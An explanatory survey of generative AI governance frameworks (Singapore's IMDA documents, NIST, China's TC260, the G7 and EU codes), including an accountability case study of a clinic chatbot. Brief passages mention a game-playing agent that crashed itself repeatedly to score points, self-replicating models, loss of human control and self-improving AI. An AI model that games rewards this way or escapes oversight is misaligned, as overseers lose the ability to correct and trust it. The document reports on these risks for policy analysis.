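# Multi-dimensional frameworks for trust and safety of generative AI

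## What these frameworks are and what they mean by trust

A framework for the trust and safety of generative AI is a published set of recommendations for organisations that build, sell or supervise AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code. Governments and companies have issued many since ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. A multi-dimensional framework groups its recommendations by area, such as training data, outside testing or accident reporting.

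Singapore's government has set out at length both the areas its frameworks cover and the reasoning behind them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital industry, wrote two documents with partners. The AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI*, a discussion paper from June 2023, has six areas. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* followed in 2024 and has nine. IMDA set up the foundation, a non-profit, to develop AI testing tools.

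### Generative AI and the chain behind an application

Most earlier commercial AI classified things or made predictions. The 2023 paper uses cats and dogs to explain how generative AI differs. A "discriminative" model learns the boundary between cat and dog pictures, so it can tell which animal a new picture shows. A generative model learns the pattern common to dog pictures, so it can produce a picture of a dog that never existed.

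Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains on very broad data and other organisations adapt. These organisations can train it further on their own material (fine-tuning) or give it an instruction in ordinary language (a prompt). This saves each company from training its own model, but a flaw in the foundation model can pass into every application that relies on it, including uses its designers did not foresee.

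The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The deployer builds an application on the model or offers one to the public, and the end-user is the person who uses the application. IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* (July 2026) list Singapore Airlines' Kris chatbot as an example of a customer-service application. The airline is the deployer, and a passenger who asks Kris about baggage is an end-user. One company can hold two roles, as OpenAI does by training the GPT models and offering ChatGPT.

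For simplicity, the 2024 framework uses "deployer" for both the firm that writes an application and the firm that offers it to customers, though a footnote acknowledges that these may be different firms. Singapore's privacy regulator has since separated the two roles. Its 2026 guidelines on personal data distinguish model providers, system providers and system deployers, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026) reports that deployers bear the primary responsibility for compliance.

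The chain omits people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as a woman whose face appears in a faked video. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, found a similar gap in the European Commission's first proposal for the Act. The draft defined providers, users and distributors, but gave no role to the people an AI system makes decisions about.

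### Principles, risks and dimensions

A principle is a quality that a system or its makers ought to have, such as fairness. A risk is something that could go wrong and do harm, such as a chatbot giving a false answer that sounds right. A dimension is an area of action, such as incident reporting, which requires somebody to open a channel for reports, decide which events count and tell the right people about them.

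One risk can fall under several dimensions. Three dimensions of Singapore's 2024 framework help address false answers, though none is devoted to them: development and deployment, testing, and incident reporting. Developers can reduce false answers through further training, and deployers can have the model draw its answers from a reliable set of documents. Testers can measure how many errors remain, deployers can warn users about them, and users can report those they encounter. The framework states that "no single intervention will be a silver bullet," and the need to combine measures like these is the best reason for having several dimensions.

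In practice, these labels overlap and change. Both Singapore documents list accountability as a principle and as a dimension. Between 2023 and 2024, the list of principles dropped explainability (people's ability to understand why a system produced a given output) and added security, and neither document explains why.

A framework of this kind is advice, and an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule. A standard is a specification agreed by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, usually precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company meets it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the responsible adoption of AI within organisations. Companies can normally choose whether to follow a standard, but they must obey a law such as the EU's AI Act. Standards can still gain legal force, because a company that follows an officially recognised "harmonised"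 standard is presumed to comply with the Act. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* examines this arrangement.

Singapore has so far relied on advice to govern AI. In 2026, the law firm White & Case reported in its *AI Watch* tracker that no statute there regulates AI directly. Older laws still apply, however. For instance, a company must register a medical device that contains AI before anyone uses it. IMDA has kept adding to the advice, and in 2026 it issued a separate framework for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over several steps.

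### The discussion paper of June 2023

IMDA released the paper on 7 June 2023, together with the news that the AI Verify Foundation had launched, as PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) records. Its co-author was Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investor Temasek. The paper names six risks:

1. Mistakes and "hallucinations". Models give false answers in a confident tone, with no measure of how uncertain they are. IMDA and Aicadium would rather call this "confabulation", since the model is filling gaps and has no intent to deceive.
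2. Privacy and confidentiality. Models can memorise records from their training data and reproduce them on request. Users can also give secrets away, as Samsung employees reportedly did when they pasted source code into ChatGPT.
3. Disinformation, toxic content and cyber-threats at scale. The security firm Check Point used generative models to assemble a whole attack, from the phishing email to the malicious program, without writing a line of code.
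4. Copyright. Developers train models on protected works, and the output can imitate an artist's style, which the law may not protect.
5. Bias that travels downstream. Image generators that received the prompt "African worker" tended to show people in ragged clothes with primitive tools, while "European worker" brought up happy, affluent ones.
6. Values and alignment, meaning the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what its designers actually want. One game-playing agent crashed itself again and again because crashing earned points. An assistant that avoids all harm may be useless, and one that tries above all to help may produce toxic answers.

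These risks do not all belong to the same category. Copyright is a dispute between groups with opposed interests, and better engineering will not settle it. Misalignment is more a cause of harm than a harm in itself, and it can lead to several of the other risks on the list. The list also has gaps. The paper acknowledges warnings that very powerful AI could threaten human existence, but sets them aside to concentrate on immediate effects. It mentions emotional attachment to chatbots only in part of a footnote. By 2026, IMDA was naming addiction and self-harm as risks that may be especially salient for companion chatbots.

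In response to the six risks, IMDA and Aicadium proposed a "practical, risk-based and accretive" approach. "Risk-based" means that safeguards should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. The paper does not define "accretive", but its call to "learn, iterate and evolve" indicates that governments should add safeguards in steps, as experience grows.

### From six dimensions to nine

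The approach had six dimensions in 2023. A January 2024 draft of the later framework had nine (Fox Rothschild, *AIVF, IMDA Propose Model Governance Framework for Generative AI*, 2024), and the final version kept that number.

| Dimension in 2023 | What it chiefly called for | Dimension in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A clear division of responsibility; standard information about models; labels on AI-generated content | Accountability, and Content provenance |
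| Data use | Openness about types of training data; clearer rules on privacy and copyright | Data |
| Model development and deployment | Openness about how developers build and test models; common measures for comparing them | Trusted development and deployment |
| Assurance and evaluation | Testing by independent parties and the open-source community | Testing and assurance |
| Safety and alignment research | Investment in ways to understand and control models | Safety and alignment research and development |
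| Generative AI for public good | Consumer education, training for workers, help for small firms | AI for public good |
| None | | Incident reporting |
| None | | Security |

Content provenance, which is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed, was part of accountability but became a separate dimension. The change makes sense because developers and deployers can divide responsibility between themselves by agreement, while provenance depends on watermarking technology and on publishers and social media platforms, most of which did not help make the model.

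In 2023 IMDA and Aicadium put standard disclosures about a model, which they compared to nutrition labels, under accountability. The 2024 framework also moved these disclosures, which it calls "food labels", to development and deployment. Accountability now covers redress through indemnities, insurance and changes to liability law that would help end-users after something has gone wrong.

Incident reporting was a new dimension in the 2024 framework, although the 2023 paper had mentioned vulnerability reporting in parentheses under assurance. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone finds, ideally before it hurts anyone, whereas an incident has already happened. The 2024 framework covers both, on the grounds that no software, including AI, is foolproof.

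The other added dimension was security, which covers attacks on the AI itself. Examples include hostile instructions that an attacker types in ordinary language and malicious code hidden inside a model. The 2023 paper mentioned such attacks only briefly and focused on criminals who use AI to attack other people.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Both Singapore documents promise trust without defining it. Here, trust means a person's willingness to rely on a system whose workings they cannot check. Trustworthiness means the qualities of the system, and of the people and organisations behind it, that would justify that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Studying people can therefore show whether they trust a chatbot, but finding out whether it is trustworthy requires studying the chatbot and the company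 that runs it.

Trust is also specific to a task. The philosopher Russell Hardin's formula is that A trusts B to do X. A person can sensibly trust a chatbot to tidy up a letter but not trust it with the dose of a medicine.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. People rely on an alarm clock, for example, but don't feel betrayed when it breaks. On this view, people can rely on AI but not trust it. The objection is fair, but it does little to weaken the frameworks, because companies are responsible for their chatbots. If a company promises to keep conversations private and then sells them, its customers can justifiably feel betrayed.

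A system can deserve trust without getting it. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill describes parents in Britain and Germany who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles, which put their own and other people's children at risk. Similarly, if a hospital bought an AI program that detected dangerous drug combinations very accurately, but every doctor ignored its warnings, patients would gain nothing from it even though the program was trustworthy.

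The opposite failure, in which people trust a system that does not merit it for the task at hand, has already happened with chatbots. IMDA cites a case reported in 2025 in which a user was hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide. It also cites lawyers who filed court documents containing case law that a chatbot had invented, and courts punished some of these lawyers.

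The two failures need different remedies. The doctors might come to trust the program if they saw evidence of its accuracy in a form they could use. A campaign to build confidence in chatbots would only have made things worse for the man with the sodium bromide. This is why O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, rejects more trust as a goal and wants "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" instead. Opinion polls cannot measure whether people place and refuse trust intelligently. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill discusses, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures measure attitudes to two professions, but a patient cannot use them to judge a particular doctor. To make that judgment, a person needs evidence they can understand of the doctor's competence, honesty and reliability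 in the matter at hand.

Policy documents often blur trust and trustworthiness. The 2024 framework recommends outside testing as a way for companies to "demonstrate trust with their end-users". Strictly, a company can demonstrate only its trustworthiness, and users decide whether to trust it. The 2026 chatbot guidelines are more careful. In them, IMDA says it wants neither "blind faith" nor "excessive scepticism".

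Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act equated trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable, and left most judgements about acceptability to developers. Citizens may judge the same risks differently. Trustworthiness must also be maintained while a system is in use, which approval before sale cannot guarantee. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, written about the Act as adopted, gives a more favourable reading. It treats the CE mark on high-risk systems as a proxy for trustworthiness that people can rely on without examining the system, as they do when buying a kettle. This works as long as those responsible for the mark are trustworthy.

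### The assumption behind the frameworks

The frameworks are based on the claim that safeguards produce trust and trust produces adoption. The 2023 paper predicts a "virtuous cycle" in which trusted and responsible use spurs innovation and brings in more users. According to the 2024 framework, a trusted ecosystem "helps people embrace AI with confidence". IMDA's 2026 guidelines open with the words "Innovation thrives on trust". In 2020, the European Commission similarly called trustworthiness a prerequisite for the uptake of AI. The claim is especially convenient for IMDA, which describes itself as both an economic developer and a regulator, because the two roles do not conflict if safeguards bring in customers.

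The claim holds only if organisations put the safeguards in place, the safeguards make systems more trustworthy, the public notices the improvement, and people use AI more because of it. However, IMDA itself describes a "gap between adoption and trust" in 2026, with many people using generative AI despite their reservations about it.

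## How official and industry frameworks divide the subject

Other governments and companies also want people to trust AI, but they divide the work differently from Singapore. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and China's cybersecurity standards committee start from lists of risks. The G7 starts from actions it wants developers to take, and the European Union starts from duties that are already law. A framework's starting point largely determines who has to act and what they have to act on.

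### Lists of risks

NIST develops measurements and standards for industry and does not regulate AI companies. It published a general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The supplement, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is better known as the Generative AI Profile and covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several match Singapore's six, including false answers, leaks of personal data, bias and copyright. It also covers risks outside Singapore's six, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, the environmental cost of computing, emotional entanglement with a chatbot, and components from unvetted suppliers.

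NIST groups its recommended actions under the four functions of its general framework and tags each action with the risks it addresses from this list. Govern covers an organisation's policies and roles, Map covers working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers responding to the results. Under Govern, for example, NIST advises organisations to plan how they would halt a system that poses unacceptable risks, and tags this action with weapons information, information security and information integrity. A security team can use the information security tag to find the actions relevant to its work.

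This grid suits a company that already has a risk department. It is less useful to a government deciding who should do what, because many actions could fall to a model developer, a bank or a hospital, and NIST leaves each organisation to work out which apply to it. The working group behind the profile deliberately kept to governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. NIST included only risks already supported by empirical evidence and excluded "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems.

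The profile is voluntary. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the profile in 2026. The general framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice that now heads NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The instruction does not name the generative AI profile, but applying it there would affect at least three of the profile's twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

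China's SAC/TC260 committee sorts AI risks by their source. Version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) separated "inherent" risks, which arise from the technology itself, from risks in how people apply it, and set out technical measures for each group. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added "derivative" risks, meaning wider effects on society such as lost jobs. It also has technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

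The Chinese committee includes dangers that NIST left out as speculative. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about humans losing control of AI. The committee also assigns security responsibilities to users, as well as to developers and service providers, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). Singapore's 2024 framework treats users mainly as people to protect, and their own responsibilities, such as keeping to the terms of use, are covered in a footnote.

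Version 2.0 is guidance, but China also has more specific rules, including the national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a note with the English translation, it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. Comparisons of China with other countries should use the framework for what Chinese experts worry about and the standard for what they expect of a service.

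### Lists of actions and duties

The G7, a forum of seven wealthy democracies, wrote its code in 2023 under Japan's presidency. G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions:

1. Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Deal with weaknesses and misuse that appear after release.
3. Publish what a system can and cannot do.
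4. Share information about risks and incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies.
6. Invest in security, including protection for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).
7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content.
8. Prioritise research that reduces risk.
9. Direct AI at problems such as the climate crisis, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
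11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Every action in the G7 code is meant for organisations that develop advanced AI. This makes the code easier to turn into a checklist than NIST's grid. It also let the G7 raise dangers that only such developers could cause or prevent. For example, the G7 asks them to watch for models that copy themselves or train other models, which NIST's profile, written the following year, does not list among its twelve risks. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes the wider package containing the code as the first of its kind that the G7's leaders agreed on.

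The code is voluntary, and the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, to find a way to monitor its use. This led to a public questionnaire, which opened in February 2025. Brookings counts 39 questions in seven sections in the original version. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, and OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

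The new form has in effect updated the code without changing its text. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* separates model developers, application developers and deployers, and marks which questions suit each of them. It also includes questions about AI agents, which the 2023 code doesn't mention. Respondents can report, for instance, whether they limit the tools an agent may use, require human approval for sensitive actions or log what the agent does.

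The tick-box format has weaknesses. One question covers safeguards that promote lawful use of training data. Some of the possible answers are real safeguards, such as keeping a copyright policy and respecting a website's "do not train" tags. But a company could tick two others, hiring an intellectual property lawyer and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the data, without changing how it collects data. "Non-consumptive use" sounds more like a legal argument that training needs no permission than a protection for the people who own the work.

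Under the 2025 terms, OECD staff check that the organisation submitting a form is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of its answers. OECD says that including an organisation on the public list does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is similar, but it explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet duties they already have under a law, the AI Act. General-purpose models are roughly what other texts on this subject call foundation models. The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of these models, while a much longer one on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

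Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Signatories can use the code to show the regulator that they comply, while other companies have to show this some other way. Companies can also sign only some of the code's chapters. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the one on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

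### Singapore's categories in other texts

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide on generative AI in 2025 that reuses Singapore's nine dimensions as its policy recommendations. The guide is voluntary because ASEAN works by consensus and has no regulator that could impose rules on companies in its member states. Reusing the list gives governments in the region a shared vocabulary. But because ASEAN did not arrive at the list independently, the agreement between the two documents is weak evidence that nine is the right number.

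Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents has four dimensions and does not reuse the earlier nine. Under it, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, keep named people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help end-users to use it responsibly. For example, a company that lets an agent issue refunds could cap the amount, name a manager who answers for mistakes, test the agent before launch, and tell customers they are dealing with an AI agent.

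These four dimensions cover the tasks of a deployer. Training data, content provenance, safety research and public benefit are no longer separate headings, presumably because a company that installs an agent usually did not train the underlying model. The nine dimensions in the 2024 list describe what a whole country might need to do about generative AI, and most organisations can act on only some of them.

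### Industry frameworks

Companies and business groups have published frameworks with narrower or different aims. In its 2023 blueprint for governing AI, Microsoft mostly made proposals to governments. It called for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, and for separate legal duties for applications, models and the data centres that run them. It also proposed licences for the most capable models. The document is now of historical interest, but its separation of layers preceded similar efforts to divide responsibility along the chain from developer to deployer.

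Google's Secure AI Framework, also from 2023, is written for security teams. Its six elements extend ordinary security practice to AI, for instance by monitoring for attacks on models and automating defences. Google has since extended the framework to agents. Nearly all of it would fit within the security dimension of Singapore's scheme. It leaves out copyright and public benefit, which is reasonable for a security framework, but a company that adopted it alone could not reasonably claim to have covered the trustworthiness of its AI.

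The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which brings together companies, governments and academics, split the subject by audience. In January 2024 it issued three papers: one on building safeguards into models at each stage of their life, one for companies adopting generative AI, and one on international governance.

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard differs from all of these because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The auditor examines the company's management system, checking whether the company has assigned roles, assessed the impact of its AI, controlled the quality of its data and reviewed its own performance. Companies choose controls from an annex and must justify any they leave out. A certificate is evidence of how a company runs its AI work, but it is not a test result for any particular model, and a well-managed company can still release a chatbot that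 gives false answers.

### What each official framework covers

The table compares four official frameworks with Singapore's nine dimensions. "Full" means the framework makes recommendations on most of what Singapore puts under a dimension, and "partial" means it makes recommendations on some of it. The grades measure scope, not strictness. ASEAN's guide would score "full" throughout because it uses the same nine dimensions.

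| Singapore's dimension | NIST profile | G7 code | EU code | China's framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Data | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Trusted development and deployment | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Incident reporting | Full | Full | Full, for the most advanced models | Full |
| Testing and assurance | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
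| Security | Full | Full | Full, for the most advanced models | Full |
| Content provenance | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Safety and alignment research | None | Full | None | Full |
| AI for public good | Partial | Full | None | Partial |

The four frameworks agree most on development, incidents and security. All score only "partial" on testing because none sets up a scheme to accredit outside testers as competent and independent, which Singapore hopes to see eventually. The EU code is blank for content provenance because the European Commission assigned the labelling of AI-generated content to a separate code.

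On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). First, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

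The second and third guardrails correspond closely to Singapore's incident reporting and outside testing. The first is broader than any single one of the nine dimensions and reflects a fear, growing since 2024, that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The guardrails do not cover training data, content provenance or compensation for victims. The compact is still a proposal, which Britain hopes to get agreed during its G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

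### Why liability, research and public benefit drop out

No framework in the table scores "full" on accountability, and the main gap is redress. Under these frameworks, organisations should assign roles and manage suppliers, but the frameworks do not settle who pays when AI harms someone, because liability is a matter for legislatures and courts. NIST cannot change American liability law, and the G7 code expressly leaves each jurisdiction to take its own approach. The EU has product liability rules, but they are not in the law that the EU code explains. Singapore's framework is addressed to policymakers as well as companies, so it can raise insurance and changes to the law, but it only recommends that policymakers consider them.

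The frameworks' different audiences also explain much of why they treat research differently. NIST wrote its profile for any organisation that uses generative AI, including those, such as regional banks, that have no laboratory for studying alignment. The G7 code is for developers of the most advanced systems, who do have laboratories. Singapore addresses its call for research partly to governments, which can fund it and connect their AI safety institutes. The EU also funds AI research, but its code explains existing duties, so it is a poor place to ask companies for new spending.

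Public benefit is the hardest dimension to turn into a duty. A regulator can check whether a company reported an accident on time, but would struggle to judge whether it had done enough for global health. This is presumably why the EU code omits the topic and NIST's profile covers it only as a risk to the environment. The G7 asks developers to prioritise the climate crisis, health and education, and it can do so because companies face no penalty for ignoring the request. IMDA has another reason to include public benefit, since its role in economic development already includes training workers and helping small firms.

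The number of dimensions a text covers is therefore a poor guide to its legal force. Of the four texts, the EU code covers the fewest dimensions but has the firmest legal backing.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework with those of another, which helps companies that operate in several countries avoid starting again with each framework. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published one linking NIST's general framework with AI Verify, Singapore's framework and toolkit for testing AI. A company that has completed AI Verify's checks can use the crosswalk to see which of NIST's recommendations it has already addressed and which remain. Because both bodies agreed on the matches, the company does not have to rely on a consultant's reading of the two texts.

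The NIST framework and the G7 code can make different demands in similar wording, so an official crosswalk does not make them equivalent. For example, a crosswalk would sensibly pair their clauses on testing before and after deployment. NIST advises organisations to "establish policies" for evaluating a model's risky capabilities "through internal and external evaluations", while the G7 code calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures".

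Yet a company could meet the literal terms of NIST's clause by writing a policy, whereas the G7 asks for the tests themselves. The G7 also wants the outside testers to be independent, which a consultant hired and directed by the developer may not be. NIST mentions independent evaluations elsewhere in the profile, but again as something that an organisation's policies should provide for. A crosswalk that records only a match would hide these differences.

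Some crosswalks state how closely two clauses match. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), a private mapping of NIST's profile to a catalogue of security controls, follows a method devised by NIST that treats each requirement as a set. Two requirements may be equal, overlap, or have nothing in common, or one may contain the other. The two testing clauses would count as overlapping, so a company could see that meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other.

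Crosswalks also go out of date. The 2023 table refers to version 1.0 of NIST's framework, which NIST is now rewriting, so IMDA and NIST will have to recheck their matches once the new version appears.

### Scorecards of models

Researchers also use the word "dimension" differently, to mean a quality they can measure in a model. TrustLLM, a well-known academic benchmark published in 2024, tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets and scored them for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Such scores help a deployer choose between models, and they can serve as evidence under NIST's Measure function or the G7's first action.

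Benchmarks do not assign duties to anyone. A model could rank first for truthfulness even if its developer had no channel for reporting accidents and no plan to compensate the people it harmed. This limit affected TrustLLM, which names eight dimensions of trustworthiness but benchmarks only six. It leaves out transparency and accountability, which depend heavily on what a company discloses and answers for, and researchers cannot find that out by questioning its model.

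## Accountability along the development chain

Both Singapore documents list accountability first among their dimensions. A company is accountable if somebody else can demand an explanation of how it carried out a duty and impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Accountability is hard to arrange when several companies contribute to one application, because each can blame the others.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions between appointments. A software vendor built the chatbot on a modified version of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and change. An anonymous programmer had retrained this version to refuse fewer medical questions and uploaded it to a model-sharing site. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The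 chatbot tells her she can, without mentioning that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

Responsibility is a duty, such as a vendor's duty to test a clinic's chatbot on common drug combinations. The vendor is accountable for that duty if the clinic, a regulator or a court can make it show what it tested. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate a harmed patient, and in some areas of law a company can be liable even if it was not careless. Transparency is only the supply of information, so the clinic could publish every known fault of its chatbot and still ignore the patient's complaints.

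In its 2026 chatbot guidelines, IMDA links transparency to accountability, arguing that deployers who state their safety commitments give the public a standard to judge them by. That is true, but the guidelines are voluntary, and a standard achieves little unless somebody can make deployers respond when they fall short of it.

### Shared responsibility

Singapore took its model of accountability from cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish how they divide responsibility for security with their cloud customers. The provider secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures the applications it runs there. A clinic that stores patient records in the cloud is therefore responsible if it forgets to set a password, while the provider is responsible if an intruder gets in through the provider's own machines. Because both sides know the division beforehand, neither can assume that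 the other is covering its share.

The 2023 paper proposed that policymakers and developers draw up a similar division for generative AI. In its 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation added that duties should follow each party's level of control, so that whoever can protect end-users has to do it. The division may also need to vary with the type of model, because a deployer that downloads open weights can retrain them, while one that uses a closed model through the developer's servers can change little about it.

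The foundation wants model developers to lead this work because they know their models best. Cloud providers had already begun to extend their own divisions of responsibility to AI, starting with security, and the foundation saw this as a pattern for other safety concerns. It left most of the detail for later, acknowledging in a footnote that the allocation "will need to be worked out gradually".

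For the clinic's chatbot, allocation by control would look roughly like this:

| Party | What it controls | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Training, testing before release, the decision to publish the weights | Test for dangerous medical answers and publish the results |
| Anonymous programmer | The retraining that reduced refusals | State what changed and what it may have broken |
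| Vendor | Choice of model, instructions to it, the documents it consults | Check where the model came from and test the finished chatbot on drug questions |
| Clinic | Which patients use it, for what, and with what supervision | Limit it to suitable questions, monitor it and switch it off if it fails |

The 2024 framework treats the vendor and the clinic as a single party, the deployer, although disputes over accountability are most likely to arise between these two.

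### Does duty follow control?

The reasoning behind this allocation has three premises:

1. Whoever controls a risk should have the duty to reduce it.
2. It is possible to tell who controls which risk.
3. Somebody can make the parties do their duty, or pay if they fail.

The first premise applies well to the vendor. The vendor chose the model and could have tested it on warfarin in an afternoon, while the patient could do neither. Giving the duty to anyone else would be slower and more expensive.

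However, someone can have a duty for reasons other than control. The clinic cannot inspect a model's weights, but it invited patients to rely on the chatbot, and they did so because it carried the clinic's name. The chatbot also saved the clinic staff time. These are good reasons for the clinic to compensate the patient even if the mistake arose somewhere it could not see. Control is therefore a better guide to who should prevent harm than to who should pay for it.

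The rule could also reward companies for giving up control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version, while one that publishes the weights can do neither and so would seem less accountable. The best way to avoid this is to consider how much control the developer had when it made each decision. The open-weight developer controlled how much it tested the model and whether to release it at all, so it should answer for those choices.

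### Can anyone find the cause?

The second premise runs into a technical difficulty because the cause of an error can be hard to find. The original model may have learned bad advice from its training data, or the retraining may have removed a warning it used to give. The vendor's software may have failed to retrieve the right leaflet, or the clinic may have supplied an old one. In ordinary software, each supplier can answer for faults in its own module. In the 2023 paper, the AI Verify Foundation and its co-authors acknowledged that finding the cause of an error in an AI application is much more complicated, because the model and the application built on it interact.

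Investigators could still look for the source of the error by putting the patient's question to the original model, the altered version and the finished chatbot, several hundred times each because the answers vary. If the original nearly always warned about bleeding and the altered version rarely did, the retraining would be the likely cause. The test requires the vendor to have kept the exact version of the model and a log of the conversation. It may also fail if every component works well alone and the error appears only when they are combined.

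A better reply is that duties set in advance do not depend on finding the cause. If the vendor never tested the chatbot on drug combinations, it failed in its duty wherever the error came from. The objection is strong against a system that assigns responsibility only after an accident, by looking for the faulty component, but the frameworks propose duties that apply beforehand. The objection still matters for compensation, since courts usually want proof that a particular failure caused a particular injury.

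### Contracts and open weights

The third premise depends on law and bargaining power as well as on technology. A vendor might supply the chatbot "as is" under its standard contract and limit any payout to a year's fees. A large hospital group could negotiate these terms, but a small clinic would probably accept them. The contract would then assign the risk to the party with the least technical knowledge, even if allocating it by control would place it elsewhere.

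A published division of duties would help the clinic somewhat, because the clinic could cite it as an industry norm when a vendor offered less. Mandatory law helps more. Under the EU's new product liability rules, companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability for software defects, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The patient signed nothing with the vendor, so it would be odd for a contract between two businesses to decide what she could recover.

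Another objection is that nobody upstream controls a model once its weights are open. The developer cannot recall it, and nobody knows who the programmer is. On this point, the 2024 framework mainly advises deployers to download models from reputable platforms, to reduce the risk of tampering. This would not have helped the clinic, because the programmer openly offered a model that refused less, rather than tampering with the file in secret, and a reputable site may well host such models.

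Despite this objection, the patient can still blame the vendor, which could have chosen a model with a known maker or tested this one properly. By building on an unknown developer's model, the vendor took over the control that the developer had given up. But small vendors are attracted to open-weight models partly because they are cheap, and these vendors may lack the money or medical expertise to do the testing.

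### The deployer answers first

Under IMDA's 2026 guidelines, the deployer, here the clinic, is primarily responsible for informing users, and it should assess the risks and put safeguards in place before launch. IMDA reasons that when something goes wrong, users expect answers from the deployer before anyone upstream. Model providers should give deployers current information about their models. Deployers can then pass on what matters to users through a chatbot info card, a short public summary of what the chatbot does and how safe it is.

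This spares the patient from tracing the model's history. She complains to the clinic, which takes the matter up with its vendor. But the guidelines create no right to compensation. They also assume that the model has a provider who will answer questions, which is not the case when the developer is an anonymous programmer.

### What the patient could claim

The 2024 framework suggests indemnities, updated liability law and possibly no-fault insurance as safety nets for harms that duties set in advance do not prevent.

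An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal losses. By 2024 Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to offer indemnities for certain risks, such as third-party copyright claims over the use of their AI products. The AI Verify Foundation interprets this as an implicit acknowledgement that developers are responsible for their training data and for how their models are used. That interpretation seems too generous, because developers have a commercial reason to offer this protection. Copyright holders are often companies with lawyers, and a business customer that fears a lawsuit from one may not buy the product. A copyright indemnity would help the clinic if a photographer sued over a picture in its newsletter, but it would not help the patient.

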